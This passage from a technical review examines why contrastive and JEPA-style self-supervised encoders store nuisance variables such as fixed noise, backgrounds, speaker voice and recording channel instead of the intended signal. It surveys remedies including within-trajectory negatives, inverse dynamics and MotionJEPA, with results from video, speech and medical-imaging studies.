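where ξₜ is fresh noise and α lies between 0 and 1. The square root keeps the strength of the noise the same whatever the value of α. The correlation between two frames falls exponentially with the time between them, at a rate given by the correlation time τ = −1/ln α. At α = 0 every frame has new noise, at α = 0.9 the correlation time is about 9.5 frames, and at α = 1 the noise never changes within a sequence. A separate constant σ sets its strength.

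Both models handled changing noise well, but with fixed noise the probe's error rose with the strength of the noise until it was close to random guessing. For the pendulum, fixed noise also raises the error of a model trained with labels, because it hides the same parts of the picture in both frames, but DySIB's error was well above that baseline. At intermediate correlation times, the dot model's error rose steadily as the noise became more persistent, with the main transition where the correlation time roughly equalled the length of the sequence.

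Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why standard training failed. For the dot, Gulati and Nemenman tried 50 random combinations of settings in every condition, about 17,500 training runs in all, and reported the run with the lowest probe error. Standard training failed even with this selection, which makes the reported errors optimistic for every method because a user without labels couldn't choose settings this way.

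Plotting DySIB's outputs, restricted to two, showed what had gone wrong. Without noise, or with changing noise, the points formed a ring, and position along the ring followed the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the ring broke up into clusters, one for each sequence. Each sequence still traced an arc that reflected the pendulum's movement, but the arcs didn't line up across sequences, so a single probe couldn't recover the angle from all of them.

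### Negatives from the same sequence

In both models the standard negatives are across-trajectory negatives, taken from other sequences at the same time step. Gulati and Nemenman replaced them with within-trajectory negatives, taken from other moments of the same sequence. The InfoNCE loss itself stays the same. If z(n, t) is the encoder's vector for frame t of sequence n, the negatives for that frame are:

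- across-trajectory: all z(m, t) with m ≠ n
- within-trajectory: all z(n, u) with u ≠ t

With within-trajectory negatives, the probe's error under fixed noise stayed close to that of the encoder trained with labels at every noise strength tested, for both the dot and the pendulum. The pendulum's ring also reappeared, without clusters.

The loss does not directly require this alignment across sequences, because it never compares frames from two different sequences. Gulati and Nemenman attribute the alignment to training one encoder on many sequences at once. The shared predictor probably helps too, since one rule of motion is easier to learn than a separate rule for every layout.

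The change also makes training faster. With 256 sequences of 17 frames in a batch, each prediction is compared with at most 16 negatives instead of 255. A typical run took about 120 seconds, down from 200.

The lamp example shows the effect on the loss. Its 255 negatives came from other videos. Suppose that they now come from other moments of the same video, and treat the lamp's state at each of those moments as an independent draw. All 256 candidates then have the same wallpaper, so the wallpaper contributes a factor of 1 to every density ratio. The lowest average losses, in bits, become:

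| What the encoder stores | Negatives from other videos | Negatives from the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Lamp only | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| Wallpaper only | 0.24 | 8.00 |
| Lamp and wallpaper | 0.18 | 7.47 |

Encoding the wallpaper now doesn't reduce the loss at all, while encoding the lamp reduces it by the full 0.53 bits, even for an encoder that already stores the wallpaper. The best achievable loss has risen from 0.18 to 7.47 bits, although the encoder that reaches it is at least as useful as the earlier one for determining the lamp's state. Losses computed with different negatives therefore can't be used to compare the quality of encoders.

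Treating the other moments as independent is a simplification. The correlation between the lamp's states is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so it falls to about 0.11 after ten steps. In a long video, most negatives are far enough from the target that this correlation makes little difference. In a video of 17 frames, many negatives would show the lamp in the same state as the target, so storing that state would lower the loss by less.

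According to Gulati and Nemenman, the loss bounds a different conditional mutual information for each kind of negative. Across-trajectory negatives share the target's time step, so the loss bounds I(Z; Ẑ | t), the information that a frame's vector and its prediction share when the time step is known. With within-trajectory negatives, the loss bounds I(Z; Ẑ | sequence), the information that the vector and its prediction share when the sequence is known. Measuring the unconditional mutual information would require negatives drawn across both time and sequences.

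The same interpretation implies a risk that these experiments didn't test. If every video had a frame counter in the corner, encoding it wouldn't reduce the loss with across-trajectory negatives, because all candidates would show the same number. With within-trajectory negatives, the counter would identify the positive perfectly. Switching to within-trajectory negatives therefore removes shortcuts that are constant within a sequence but can create others that track time.

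Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, had earlier used negatives from the same sequence for puzzles. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes to targets in a maze, and every level has its own walls. Standard contrastive training grouped the positions by maze, in tight and isolated clusters, and said little about how close a position was to the solution. Let X be the current position, X⁺ a later one and C whatever stays constant, such as the walls. If X already reveals C, then

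I(X; X⁺ | C) = I(X; X⁺) − I(X⁺; C)

For the lamp and the wallpaper, this is 10.53 − 10 = 0.53 bits, the lamp's share.

Ziarko and colleagues put several pairs from each sequence into a batch, so that an anchor has negatives from its own sequence as well as from others. This outperformed existing methods on four of five puzzles. It also helped with the Rubik's Cube, where nothing stays constant throughout a sequence. A few moves leave much of the cube unchanged, so counting matching stickers is often enough to tell whether two states come from the same part of a sequence.

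### Where within-trajectory negatives fall short

Within-trajectory negatives work worst when the noise stays correlated for about as long as the sequence. Such noise is predictable from one frame to the next, but it changes too much between distant frames for all candidates to share it. It behaves much like the signal, so time scale alone can't separate the two. In 17-frame videos of the dot, the probe's error peaked at a correlation time of about 17 frames. The peak was barely noticeable for noise up to about twice as bright as the dot and grew with stronger noise.

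This peak fell roughly as a power of sequence length but never disappeared. Gulati and Nemenman have no theory for the rate. With across-trajectory negatives, longer sequences didn't help, because a fixed background provides the same shortcut throughout a longer video.

A sequence must also cover enough of the system's possible states. If the dot stays in one corner, no negatives show it elsewhere in the square, however long the sequence is. The simulated dot is designed to move widely, but real recordings may cover too few states.

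Periodic motion causes a different problem because the same state recurs. When a pendulum is filmed for more than one full swing, the loss treats a physically identical frame as a negative example. Gulati and Nemenman suggest limiting each sequence to a single period, but longer sequences are otherwise beneficial.

The most general drawback is that the encoder can lose useful facts that don't change. Storing the identity of an object or the layout of a room doesn't lower the loss when every candidate shares it, and an optimal encoder that outputs vectors on a sphere must discard such facts. This matters in the three-dot experiment because the encoder was supposed to capture the stationary dot too. Mixing the two kinds of negatives is a possible compromise. Gulati and Nemenman suggest choosing the mixture according to which nuisances the user wants to suppress, which requires knowing them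 in advance. They consider it an open question whether learning from recordings of moving systems is feasible without such knowledge or an extensive search over kinds of negatives.

### The same failure without negatives

Changing the negatives fixed the failure, but this doesn't show that negatives caused it, because VICReg uses no negatives and also failed with fixed noise and with the three dots.

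Several studies from 2026 find the same failure in LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA that learns to predict the effects of actions so that a robot can use it to plan. LeWM prevents constant outputs with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the vectors in a batch towards a normal distribution. It computes the penalty by projecting the vectors onto random directions and testing each projection for normality.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several such models to plan over longer periods, proves that no penalty of this type can rule out the failure. The proof covers any penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of single vectors, including those of VICReg and SIGReg. If backgrounds vary continuously, an encoder can convert the background into a uniformly distributed number, then convert that number into a vector with whatever distribution the penalty favours. This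 encoder satisfies the penalty perfectly and, like the noise-copying encoder, allows prediction without error.

They also prove that the prediction error can't be less than the variance that remains in the next vector when the full state of the scene and the action are known. Encoding an unpredictable feature therefore adds to this minimum error. Encoding a fixed background adds nothing, but neither does encoding a robot arm that follows its commands exactly, so an encoder of the arm can be just as good. The theorems show that storing only the background is an optimum, but not that training will reach it.

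In their experiments on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings whose scene changes between episodes, training did lead to this solution. They trained 15 models, using five strengths of SIGReg with three random seeds each. In all 15, replacing the actions with those of another episode eventually changed the predictions by less than 5%. In the runs that lasted beyond 50 epochs (passes through the data), changes within an episode accounted for only 0.8% to 1.6% of the variance of the vectors. Stronger regularization delayed this but didn't prevent it.

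LeWM had worked on a simulated cube-moving task, where the camera and background are the same in every episode. Zhang and colleagues relate the difference in results to the variety of scenes. Differences between episodes accounted for 75% of the variance of the vectors on DROID and 28% on the cube task.

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, tested which features survive in small games. In their version of Pong, a ball moves quickly, the model's actions control both bats, and the score changes slowly. After training on 10 million four-frame episodes, they used deep networks as probes, so that a failure would mean that the information was missing and not just hard to read. An error of 1 means that the probe did no better than guessing the average:

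| Training method | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWM, SIGReg applied over time, tuned | 0.022 | 0.972 | 1.002 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With default settings, training removed information about the ball and the bats that an untrained network's vectors contained. Tuning the settings restored most of this information in Pong, but not in two more complex games. In one of these, a running game with a jumping dinosaur, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 and then rose to 1 as training continued, and this rise did not show in the training loss.

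The version that applies SIGReg over time requires the vectors to spread out within each sequence instead of across the batch. This is the closest counterpart to within-trajectory negatives in a model without negatives, and it had a similar effect. The encoder kept the fast ball but lost the nearly constant score, and it also lost the bats. In the third game, a golf course with moving obstacles, it captured almost nothing even after tuning.

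These results suggest that the problem has the same cause in both families of methods. Training must keep the model's vectors apart, using either negatives or a penalty. If differences between sequences are enough to do this, the model can encode a fixed background without increasing its prediction error.

### Inverse dynamics and image differences as remedies

Inverse dynamics works because it penalizes an encoder that stores only the background. If the vectors are the same in every frame of a sequence, they give no information about individual actions beyond the scene itself, so the best guess is the average action for that scene. If actions are scaled to a variance of 1 and are unrelated to the scene, the average squared error is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues gave this error a weight of 50, so such an encoder would add at least 50 to the loss.

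A test on DROID measured the effect by comparing the path a model planned for the robot's hand with the path an expert took. A score of 100% means the paths are identical, and an arm that doesn't move scores 0%. Without inverse dynamics, the strongest SIGReg setting averaged 8.4% at its best point in training and ended at −81%. With inverse dynamics, the score was 30.7% and didn't decline. The test used only 16 recorded clips, and no robot carried out the plans.

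In these better models, 88% of the variance of the vectors still came from differences between episodes, so inverse dynamics evidently left the background in the vectors. It also made the encoder store the arm, which was enough to make planning possible. These results show that an encoder trained on real recordings can store a nuisance variable without losing the signal.

Inverse dynamics requires recorded actions and gives no incentive to store anything the actions don't affect. It lost the stationary dot, and in Pong it kept the bats almost perfectly but lost the ball and the score. Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy without action labels, which rewarded change in the vectors from frame to frame. Three weights for this reward gave final scores of 2.4%, −15.2% and −6.0%. The predictors continued to respond to actions, but rewarding any change also favours unpredictable changes.

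Using image differences also avoids the need for action labels. Subtracting one frame from the next removes a fixed background and leaves what moved. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* suggested feeding the model these differences, or optical flow (an estimate of how each pixel moves), but warned that the model would then miss useful parts of the background. MotionJEPA avoids this problem by using the differences only as a training target. A second encoder turns each difference image into a vector, and a small network predicts that vector from the first encoder's vectors for the two frames. SIGReg keeps both kinds of vectors from becoming constant. The second encoder and the small network are used only during training.

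Karmann and colleagues tested planning on four simulated tasks after replacing the backgrounds with wood texture, using a different crop for each sequence. The tasks were moving a cube, pushing a T-shaped block, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and travelling between two rooms. The table shows the percentage of successful plans over 25 steps:

| Training method | Cube | T-block | Arm | Rooms | Mean |
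|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 43.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.8 | 20.4 |
| LeWM, SIGReg over batch and time together | 55.2 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 99.6 | 81.8 |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 80.8 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 100.0 | 86.4 |

Over 50 steps, the mean was 11.8% for LeWM, 59.3% for inverse dynamics and 70.3% for MotionJEPA. When Karmann and colleagues removed the term that spreads out the ordinary frame vectors, MotionJEPA's mean over 25 steps fell from 81.8% to 65.4%. Information about the static scene therefore also seems to help with planning, which is plausible when the scene contains goals or obstacles.

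Gulati and Nemenman had left open whether their remedy would help models that don't use InfoNCE. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) returned to using negatives. Their method keeps LeWM's prediction loss and SIGReg and adds a contrastive term whose candidates all come from the same episode. This term measures the cosine similarity between the predicted change, ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ, and the change that would lead to each candidate j, zⱼ − zₜ. If part of the vector encodes only the background, the subtraction cancels it, so storing it neither raises nor lowers the term. The method may therefore be less likely than plain within-trajectory negatives to erase useful information that stays constant during an episode.

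The targets are also softer than in InfoNCE. A candidate frame receives more of the target probability the more its optical flow resembles that of the true next frame, so candidates with identical flow receive equal shares. This addresses the problem with periodic motion, where ordinary negatives push apart frames that show the same state.

Chen and colleagues gave each episode of the cube task its own ImageNet photograph as a background. They replaced only pixels at least a metre from the camera, so the arm and the cube stayed fully visible. LeWM's planning success fell from 74% to 52%, and the added term raised it to 78%. On LIBERO-Object, a set of robot tasks with more cluttered scenes, the term raised success from 14% to 54%. Results on four other benchmarks were about the same as LeWM's. The experiments show that adding contrast within a sequence can help a model trained without negatives,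 although the modified model does use them.

### Slowness or joint predictability

Most of these studies attribute the failure to how slowly each feature changes or how predictable it is. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that both explanations are incomplete because a feature can be worth storing for what it reveals about other features. A traffic light that changes at random is unpredictable, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop.

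They consider sets of features. An encoder's regularization fixes how much information its vectors must hold, and among the sets S that fit, an ideally trained JEPA stores one with the largest value of I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)). Here Yₜ(S) stands for the values of all the features in S at time t. Equivalently, it stores a set for which the sum of two quantities is smallest:

- the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains even when the whole current scene is known;
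- the information about those next values that the current scene contains but the set leaves out.

A fixed background adds nothing to either quantity. Noise that changes with every frame adds all its uncertainty to the first quantity. A random traffic light also adds to the first quantity, but storing its state can reduce the second quantity by more than that if the set includes the cyclist.

Under the rule, an encoder whose vectors must hold exactly 10 bits stores the whole wallpaper and leaves out the lamp. The whole wallpaper shares 10 bits with its own future, whereas nine bits of the wallpaper plus the lamp share only 9.53. If the vectors must hold 11 bits, the encoder stores both.

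Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of CIFAR-10 images, using vectors of only three numbers so that features had to compete for space. In one experiment, a light took a new random value at every step, and with probability q its current value determined which of two images would be replaced next. Probes could read the light more accurately as q increased, even though its future values remained unpredictable. In another experiment, two pairs of images competed for space in the vectors. Strengthening the link within one pair made its features easier to decode and the other pair's features harder to decode, even though the other pair had not changed.

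The theory also suggests indirect remedies. When Levy and colleagues added a task of reconstructing one image of a pair, the encoder also represented the other image better. When that task had the largest weight, probes decoded the other image almost as accurately as the reconstructed one. Supplying one image directly to the predictor also improved the encoder's representation of the other, except where the link between the two was weakest. The reconstruction experiment used one random seed, and none of the experiments used natural video.

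The theory accounts well for fixed and changing backgrounds, but the games are harder to explain. LeWM's predictor receives the actions that control Pong's bats and the dinosaur's jumps, so encoding these features should add little prediction error. Default training still lost both. Tuning recovered the bats but not the dinosaur, for which the probe's error was still 0.751. Lack of space is also an unlikely cause, since the vectors had 192 dimensions and the games had at most eight state variables, not counting velocities. The theorem describes an ideally trained encoder, so it doesn't explain why the actual encoder first learned to represent the dinosaur and then lost it.

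## Evidence from natural speech, video and medical images

In every speech recording, the speaker's voice persists throughout while the speech sounds change many times a second. For someone who wants a transcript, the voice is a naturally occurring nuisance, like the wallpaper in the earlier example, and the sounds correspond to the lamp.

### Voices and speech sounds

Van den Oord and colleagues trained their speech encoder on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English read aloud, with 251 speakers. They then fitted linear probes to single context vectors, without averaging over the recording. The probes had these accuracies (%):

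| What the probe received | Speaker (251 classes) | Phone (41 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 1.87 | 27.6 |
| MFCCs, a standard hand-designed summary of the sound | 17.6 | 39.7 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 97.4 | 64.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 98.5 | 74.6 |

The encoder stored information about both speakers and phones. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the supervised network's on speakers and ten points lower on phones. This gap doesn't show that speaker information displaced phone information, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and a linear probe couldn't read some of the phone information the encoder had stored.

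The same paper contains a better test of competition between the two. Van den Oord and colleagues retrained the encoder with negatives from different sources and measured phone accuracy (%) each time:

| Source of the negatives | Current sequence included | Current sequence excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed speakers | 64.6 | 57.3 |
| Same speaker | 65.5 | 64.6 |

With negatives only from the current sequence, the accuracy was 65.2%.

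When the negatives come from other sequences by mixed speakers, an encoder can usually find the positive by recognising the speaker's voice, without representing any speech sounds. Each processor drew its negatives from a minibatch of eight sequences. If all 251 speakers were equally common, there would be about a 97% chance that none of the other seven sequences shared the anchor's speaker. Drawing the negatives from other sequences by the same speaker removes this cue, and phone accuracy rises by 7.3 points.

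Including the current sequence helps for the same reason. Each sequence yields 128 vectors, so using every vector in the minibatch as a candidate would give 1,024 candidates, 128 of them from the anchor's own sequence. Recognising the voice would reduce the uncertainty from 10 bits to 7. To reduce it further, the encoder would need to capture something that changes within the sequence, such as the speech sounds.

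Even in the worst condition, phone accuracy was more than twice that of an untrained network. The encoder therefore lost some phone information because of the voice cue, but far from all of it. The comparison covers only phones, so it doesn't show whether same-speaker negatives made the encoder discard information about the voice. It also gives only one figure per condition, so differences of less than a percentage point could be due to chance.

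Later work suggests that models encode the speaker's voice even when it is the same in the positive and all the negatives. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) probed two contrastive predictive coding models whose negatives all came from the anchor's speaker. A linear probe still identified 40 speakers from single vectors with 99.6% accuracy for the larger model and 89.8% for the smaller one. The paper leaves open why the models encode the voice when it can't separate the candidates. One possible reason is that the same vowel sounds different from one speaker to another, so an encoder that represents the voice can predict the next sound more precisely. Encoding a background such as wallpaper doesn't improve prediction in this way, because the wallpaper doesn't change how a lamp in front of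 it looks.

A probe also identified speakers with 84.5% accuracy from a model trained with autoregressive predictive coding (APC), which predicts future frames of the sound directly and uses no negatives. An encoder can therefore store the voice without InfoNCE, although the APC and InfoNCE models differ in size, input and training data as well as in their loss.

Language is another variable that lasts for a whole recording. *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations* (De Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues, 2022) compared contrastive predictive coding models trained on one language with models trained on two. Both encoded gender and phone class. Language information was prominent only in the bilingual models, while in the monolingual ones it was weaker and spread across all the features. The density ratio predicts this if the negatives come from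 both languages. However, language also affects which sounds are likely to come next, so representing it can help a bilingual model predict them.

### When the encoder can output only a few codes

The 2018 encoder had enough capacity to represent both the speaker's voice and the phones. In *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*, Van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020) limited this capacity by replacing each vector with the nearest of 512 learned codes. They trained the model with InfoNCE on about 15 hours of English from over 100 speakers, using 17 negatives per prediction.

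The ABX test measured phone information. It takes two short stretches of speech, A and B, that differ only in the middle sound, such as "beg" and "bag", and checks whether a third stretch, X, is closer to the one with the same sounds. A and B come from one speaker and X from another, and guessing gives a 50% error. A nonlinear probe trained on whole recordings measured speaker information.

| Representation | Speaker accuracy (%) | ABX error (%) |
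|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, the encoder's input | 98.9 | 27.0 |
| Codes, same-speaker negatives | 47.4 | 13.4 |
| Codes, mixed-speaker negatives | 80.3 | 36.2 |
| Vectors without codes, same-speaker negatives | 99.7 | 16.4 |

With mixed-speaker negatives, the codes were worse than the raw spectrogram for comparing speech sounds across speakers. This matches the earlier capacity argument, in which an encoder with 1,024 possible outputs does best by using them all to encode the wallpaper. With same-speaker negatives, the limit on codes instead removed much of the information about the speaker's voice.

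Still, the ABX error doesn't prove that the mixed-speaker codes had lost the phones, because the test compares distances and doesn't train a probe. If the encoder used different codes for the same vowel in different voices, X could lie far from its match even though a trained probe could recover the vowel from every code. Whether the phones were lost or coded differently for each voice, the codes would be poor for anyone who wants one code per speech sound.

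A lower loss also doesn't reliably indicate better phone information in natural speech. Cruz Blandón and Räsänen (2020), in *Analysis of Predictive Coding Models for Phonemic Representation Learning in Small Datasets*, trained contrastive predictive coding on 2.5 hours of Mandarin and 24 hours of French. In three Mandarin runs, the correlation between the validation loss and the across-speaker ABX error was −0.71, 0.28 and 0.91. For autoregressive predictive coding (APC), the correlation was about 0.99 in both languages. The contrastive models reached nearly their best ABX error after one pass through the data, so most of their correlations describe small fluctuations around a plateau. The InfoNCE loss kept falling during this plateau, but the study doesn't identify what else the encoder was learning.

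### Removing the voice after training

If the voice and the phones occupy separate parts of the vector, a user can remove one and keep the other. Van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, noticed that the average of a recording's vectors largely identifies the speaker, since the sounds vary around the average while the voice stays constant. They therefore standardised the vectors of each recording by subtracting the average and scaling each output to unit variance. Probes on single vectors gave these accuracies (%):

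| Probe | Vectors | Phone | Speaker | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Original | 75.7 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Linear | Standardised | 77.0 | 14.8 | 55.3 |
| One hidden layer | Original | 80.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| One hidden layer | Standardised | 79.7 | 89.0 | 98.1 |

After standardising, the nonlinear probe still identified the speaker from among 40 with 89% accuracy, so much of the information about the voice remained, although the linear probe missed most of it.

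Phone accuracy barely changed, so the speaker information in the vectors had not been hurting the phone probe. It did hurt clustering, which relies on distances between vectors. When van Niekerk and colleagues grouped the vectors into 50 clusters and used the clusters as codes, standardising the vectors first reduced the across-speaker ABX error from 8.26% to 6.56%.

Liu and colleagues removed speaker information more selectively. They averaged each speaker's vectors, found the directions in which these averages differ, and deleted those directions. For the larger model, linear speaker accuracy fell from 99.6% to 17.7%, while the phone error rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. This worked because the speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the phone directions. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and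 colleagues, 2024) reports a similar separation in six models trained with several different losses, so the separation isn't specific to InfoNCE.

These operations can't show whether the voice displaced phone information during training, because deleting part of a vector doesn't restore what the encoder failed to store. Answering that requires retraining with a different incentive, as in the comparison of negatives. *Regularizing Contrastive Predictive Coding for Speech Applications* (2023) reports another such comparison, in which adding regularisation during training cut the accuracy of a linear speaker probe from 77.0% to 38.8%. On Mandarin, phone discrimination improved by 1.3 points across speakers but only 0.1 within speakers. The encoder had therefore gained little phone information and had mainly become less sensitive to who was speaking.

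However, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Eta-WavLM* that removing speaker information often damages other parts of the speech content. They propose a linear method for separating speaker information from that content in WavLM, a speech model that learns by predicting masked passages.

### Recording conditions in speaker recognition

In speaker recognition, the main nuisance is the channel, which includes the microphone, the room, the background noise and the compression of the file. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) reviews methods that learn to recognise speakers without labels. These methods usually take two segments from one utterance as a positive pair. The segments share a channel as well as a speaker, and few of the negatives share that channel. Lepage and Dehak conclude that this choice of positives leads encoders to store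 information about the channel, even when training adds artificial noise and echo.

They tested this on VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from online videos, by using its labels to pair segments of the same speaker from different videos. The table shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts wrong speakers as often as it rejects right ones. The figures are for each method's better configuration, with or without a projection head:

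| Method | How the loss keeps vectors apart | Same utterance (%) | Different videos (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Negatives (InfoNCE) | 9.05 | 3.66 | 60% |
| MoCo | Negatives (InfoNCE) | 8.49 | 3.73 | 56% |
| VICReg | Penalties on variance and correlation | 11.33 | 6.63 | 41% |
| SwAV | Balanced clusters | 11.82 | 8.17 | 31% |
| DINO | Normalised targets from a slowly updated copy | 6.04 | 4.71 | 22% |

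All five methods improved, so the problem isn't specific to InfoNCE. They had all used positive pairs that shared a channel. The two InfoNCE methods improved most, which suggests that they depend more on the choice of positives, but this doesn't show that the others had stored less of the channel. VICReg and SwAV remained well behind SimCLR even with the better pairs, so something else was also limiting them.

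False negatives probably do not explain the high error of the InfoNCE methods. When Lepage and Dehak used the labels to remove every negative spoken by the anchor's speaker, MoCo's error fell only from 8.49% to 7.92%.

The labelled pairs do more than change the channel, however. They also identify two recordings as coming from one person, who may be older or in a different mood in the second video. Lepage and Dehak (2025) avoided the labels in an earlier paper, *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling*. They assumed that ordinary training groups vectors first by recording and then by speaker, so the group nearest to an anchor's own should often contain the same voice in another recording.

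Their training data had 5,994 speakers in 145,569 videos. They sorted the vectors into 25,000 clusters, a number between the two, and took each positive from the cluster nearest to the anchor's. With a larger encoder than in the table, this cut SimCLR's error from 6.30% to 2.57%, compared with 1.72% when they chose pairs using labels. The unlabelled method achieved most of the improvement that labels gave, which would be very unlikely if the assumed grouping were badly wrong.

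Lepage and Dehak also measured the information stored in the vectors more directly. They clustered the vectors and divided how well the clusters matched the speakers by how well they matched the videos. For SimCLR, this ratio rose from about 1.01 to 1.09 with the new positives and stayed near its starting value with ordinary ones. The ratio has little room to grow, because knowing the video is enough to know the speaker. If all speakers were equally common, and all videos were too, clusters that matched the speakers perfectly would score only about 1.18. The new positives therefore closed nearly half of the gap to that score.

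Some unwanted variables cannot be separated from the signal. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, trained SimCLR on recordings from over 11,000 volunteers and tested the vectors for gender, age and accent. A linear probe recovered gender easily, while age and accent were weaker and mainly required a nonlinear probe. Training the encoder to defeat a gender classifier reduced the gender information but also made speaker verification less accurate. A stricter design that isolated the demographic information in its own part of the vector reduced accuracy further. These losses are unsurprising, since gender, age and accent all help to tell people apart. For privacy, a successful probe is itself evidence of harm, because someone could use it to infer these attributes from stored vectors.

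### Hospitals and scanners

Medical images can have the same structure as speech from online videos. Hospitals prepare tissue differently and use different scanners, so two crops of one tissue slide share stain colour and scanner sharpness as well as disease. If the negatives come from other hospitals, InfoNCE rewards an encoder for storing the stain colour and sharpness. This is a prediction from the loss, not a measurement. The earlier gains from implicit feature modification on lung scans don't test it, because the probes predicted breathing capacity, not the scanner.

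A probe that identified the hospital would show only that the vectors contain traces of it, and it could succeed partly because hospitals treat different patients. A cleaner test would be to scan the same slides on two machines, then train one encoder on positive pairs from a single scan and another on pairs with one view from each scan. If the second encoder stored less about the scanner and recognised disease better, the choice of positive pairs would explain the difference. Repeating the comparison with DINO would show how much of the effect depends on InfoNCE. The results for speakers suggest that DINO would also be affected, but less.

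### Backgrounds in natural video

*Dual Contrastive Learning for Spatio-temporal Representation* (Ding, Qian and Xiong, 2022) gives an example of the background becoming a cue in contrastive training on video. Two clips from one athletics video show the same track, but the athlete runs in one and jumps in the other. A negative from a basketball video also shows a jump, but on a court. The track identifies the positive more easily than the movement does, and the movement may even match the basketball clip instead.

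*Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (2021) reports that contrastive models tend to learn the static background and miss the motion. Its remedy is to cut out the moving region of a clip, paste it onto the background of another video, and use the result as the positive. An encoder trained this way achieved the best results at the time on three human action datasets, including Diving48, whose designers chose its videos to make the background less informative.

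An encoder can also learn to rely on backgrounds without a contrastive loss. *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (2020) notes that a network trained with labels on only three frames per video reached 85% accuracy on UCF101, a standard dataset of human actions. Three frames reveal little about motion, so much of that accuracy probably came from the scene and the objects in it. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) describes the same bias in action classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The paper adds one loss that penalises vectors from which a classifier can identify the scene, and another that penalises confident predictions when the people are masked out. Encoders trained this way transferred better to new actions and tasks.

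Unlike a classifier, a contrastive encoder can rely on the scene even when the scene is unrelated to the action, as with the grass behind the cow. In UCF101 the scene and action are related, so an encoder that stores only the scene will still predict many of the actions correctly, and high accuracy can hide the problem.

*OnlyAct* (2026) changes both the positives and the negatives to learn representations of actions from pairs of video frames without action labels. To make a positive, it pastes the moving pixels onto a different scene and shifts them to a new position. It also adds a hard negative from another moment of the original video, which has the same scene but usually a different action. An encoder that matched scenes would therefore pick the hard negative.

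*OnlyAct* cannot always replace the background in natural video. When the camera moves, the background's movement is part of the action, so *OnlyAct* keeps the original scene and changes only the colours. About 43% of the training samples received a new scene. The share was 99% for LIBERO, a set of robot tasks, and much lower for handheld and driving videos. In the remaining samples, the positive still shares its background with the anchor, and only the hard negative discourages the encoder from relying on the background.

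### Objects and backgrounds in image–text models

CLIP trains with InfoNCE on photographs and captions, so its positive is a text and has no background. A beach can still help to identify the right caption if the caption mentions a beach, or an object that people often photograph on beaches. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, measure this association between an object x and a background z by their pointwise mutual information:

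PMI(x, z) = log [ p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

This is the logarithm of a density ratio, which also determines the optimal InfoNCE score. Suppose the sea appears in 90% of albatross photographs but only 20% of all photographs. Seeing the sea then makes an albatross 4.5 times more likely, and an optimal score reflects this increase even for a photograph with no bird.

Peng and colleagues derive from the gradient of the loss that when a background and an object often appear together, training strengthens the link between the background's vector and the object's text. They report several signs of this in trained CLIP models. On Waterbirds, which places birds on matching and unusual backgrounds, accuracy was considerably lower for the worst group of images than for the best. Images showing only a background received high scores for objects that weren't there. On a gender-balanced set of photographs,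 the gap in accuracy between women and men correlated with how strongly each gender was associated with the surrounding objects.

These results show more about the classifier's decisions than a probe could, because a probe might detect the sea from a vector even if the classifier never used that information. Peng and colleagues estimated the part of each vector that came from the background and subtracted its contribution to the score. This improved both average and worst-group accuracy without any retraining. The background had therefore been affecting the model's answers and, in these tests, lowering its accuracy overall.

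These results don't show that InfoNCE causes the reliance on backgrounds. A classifier trained with labels on the same photographs would also learn that the sea predicts an albatross, because the association is in the data. The sea background differs from the numbers that experimenters planted in images and captions, which identified the matching pair but carried no information about its content. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the same networks on the same captioned photographs with a different objective, such as generating the caption, and comparing their accuracy on unusual backgrounds.

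## Trials of augmentation and view selection

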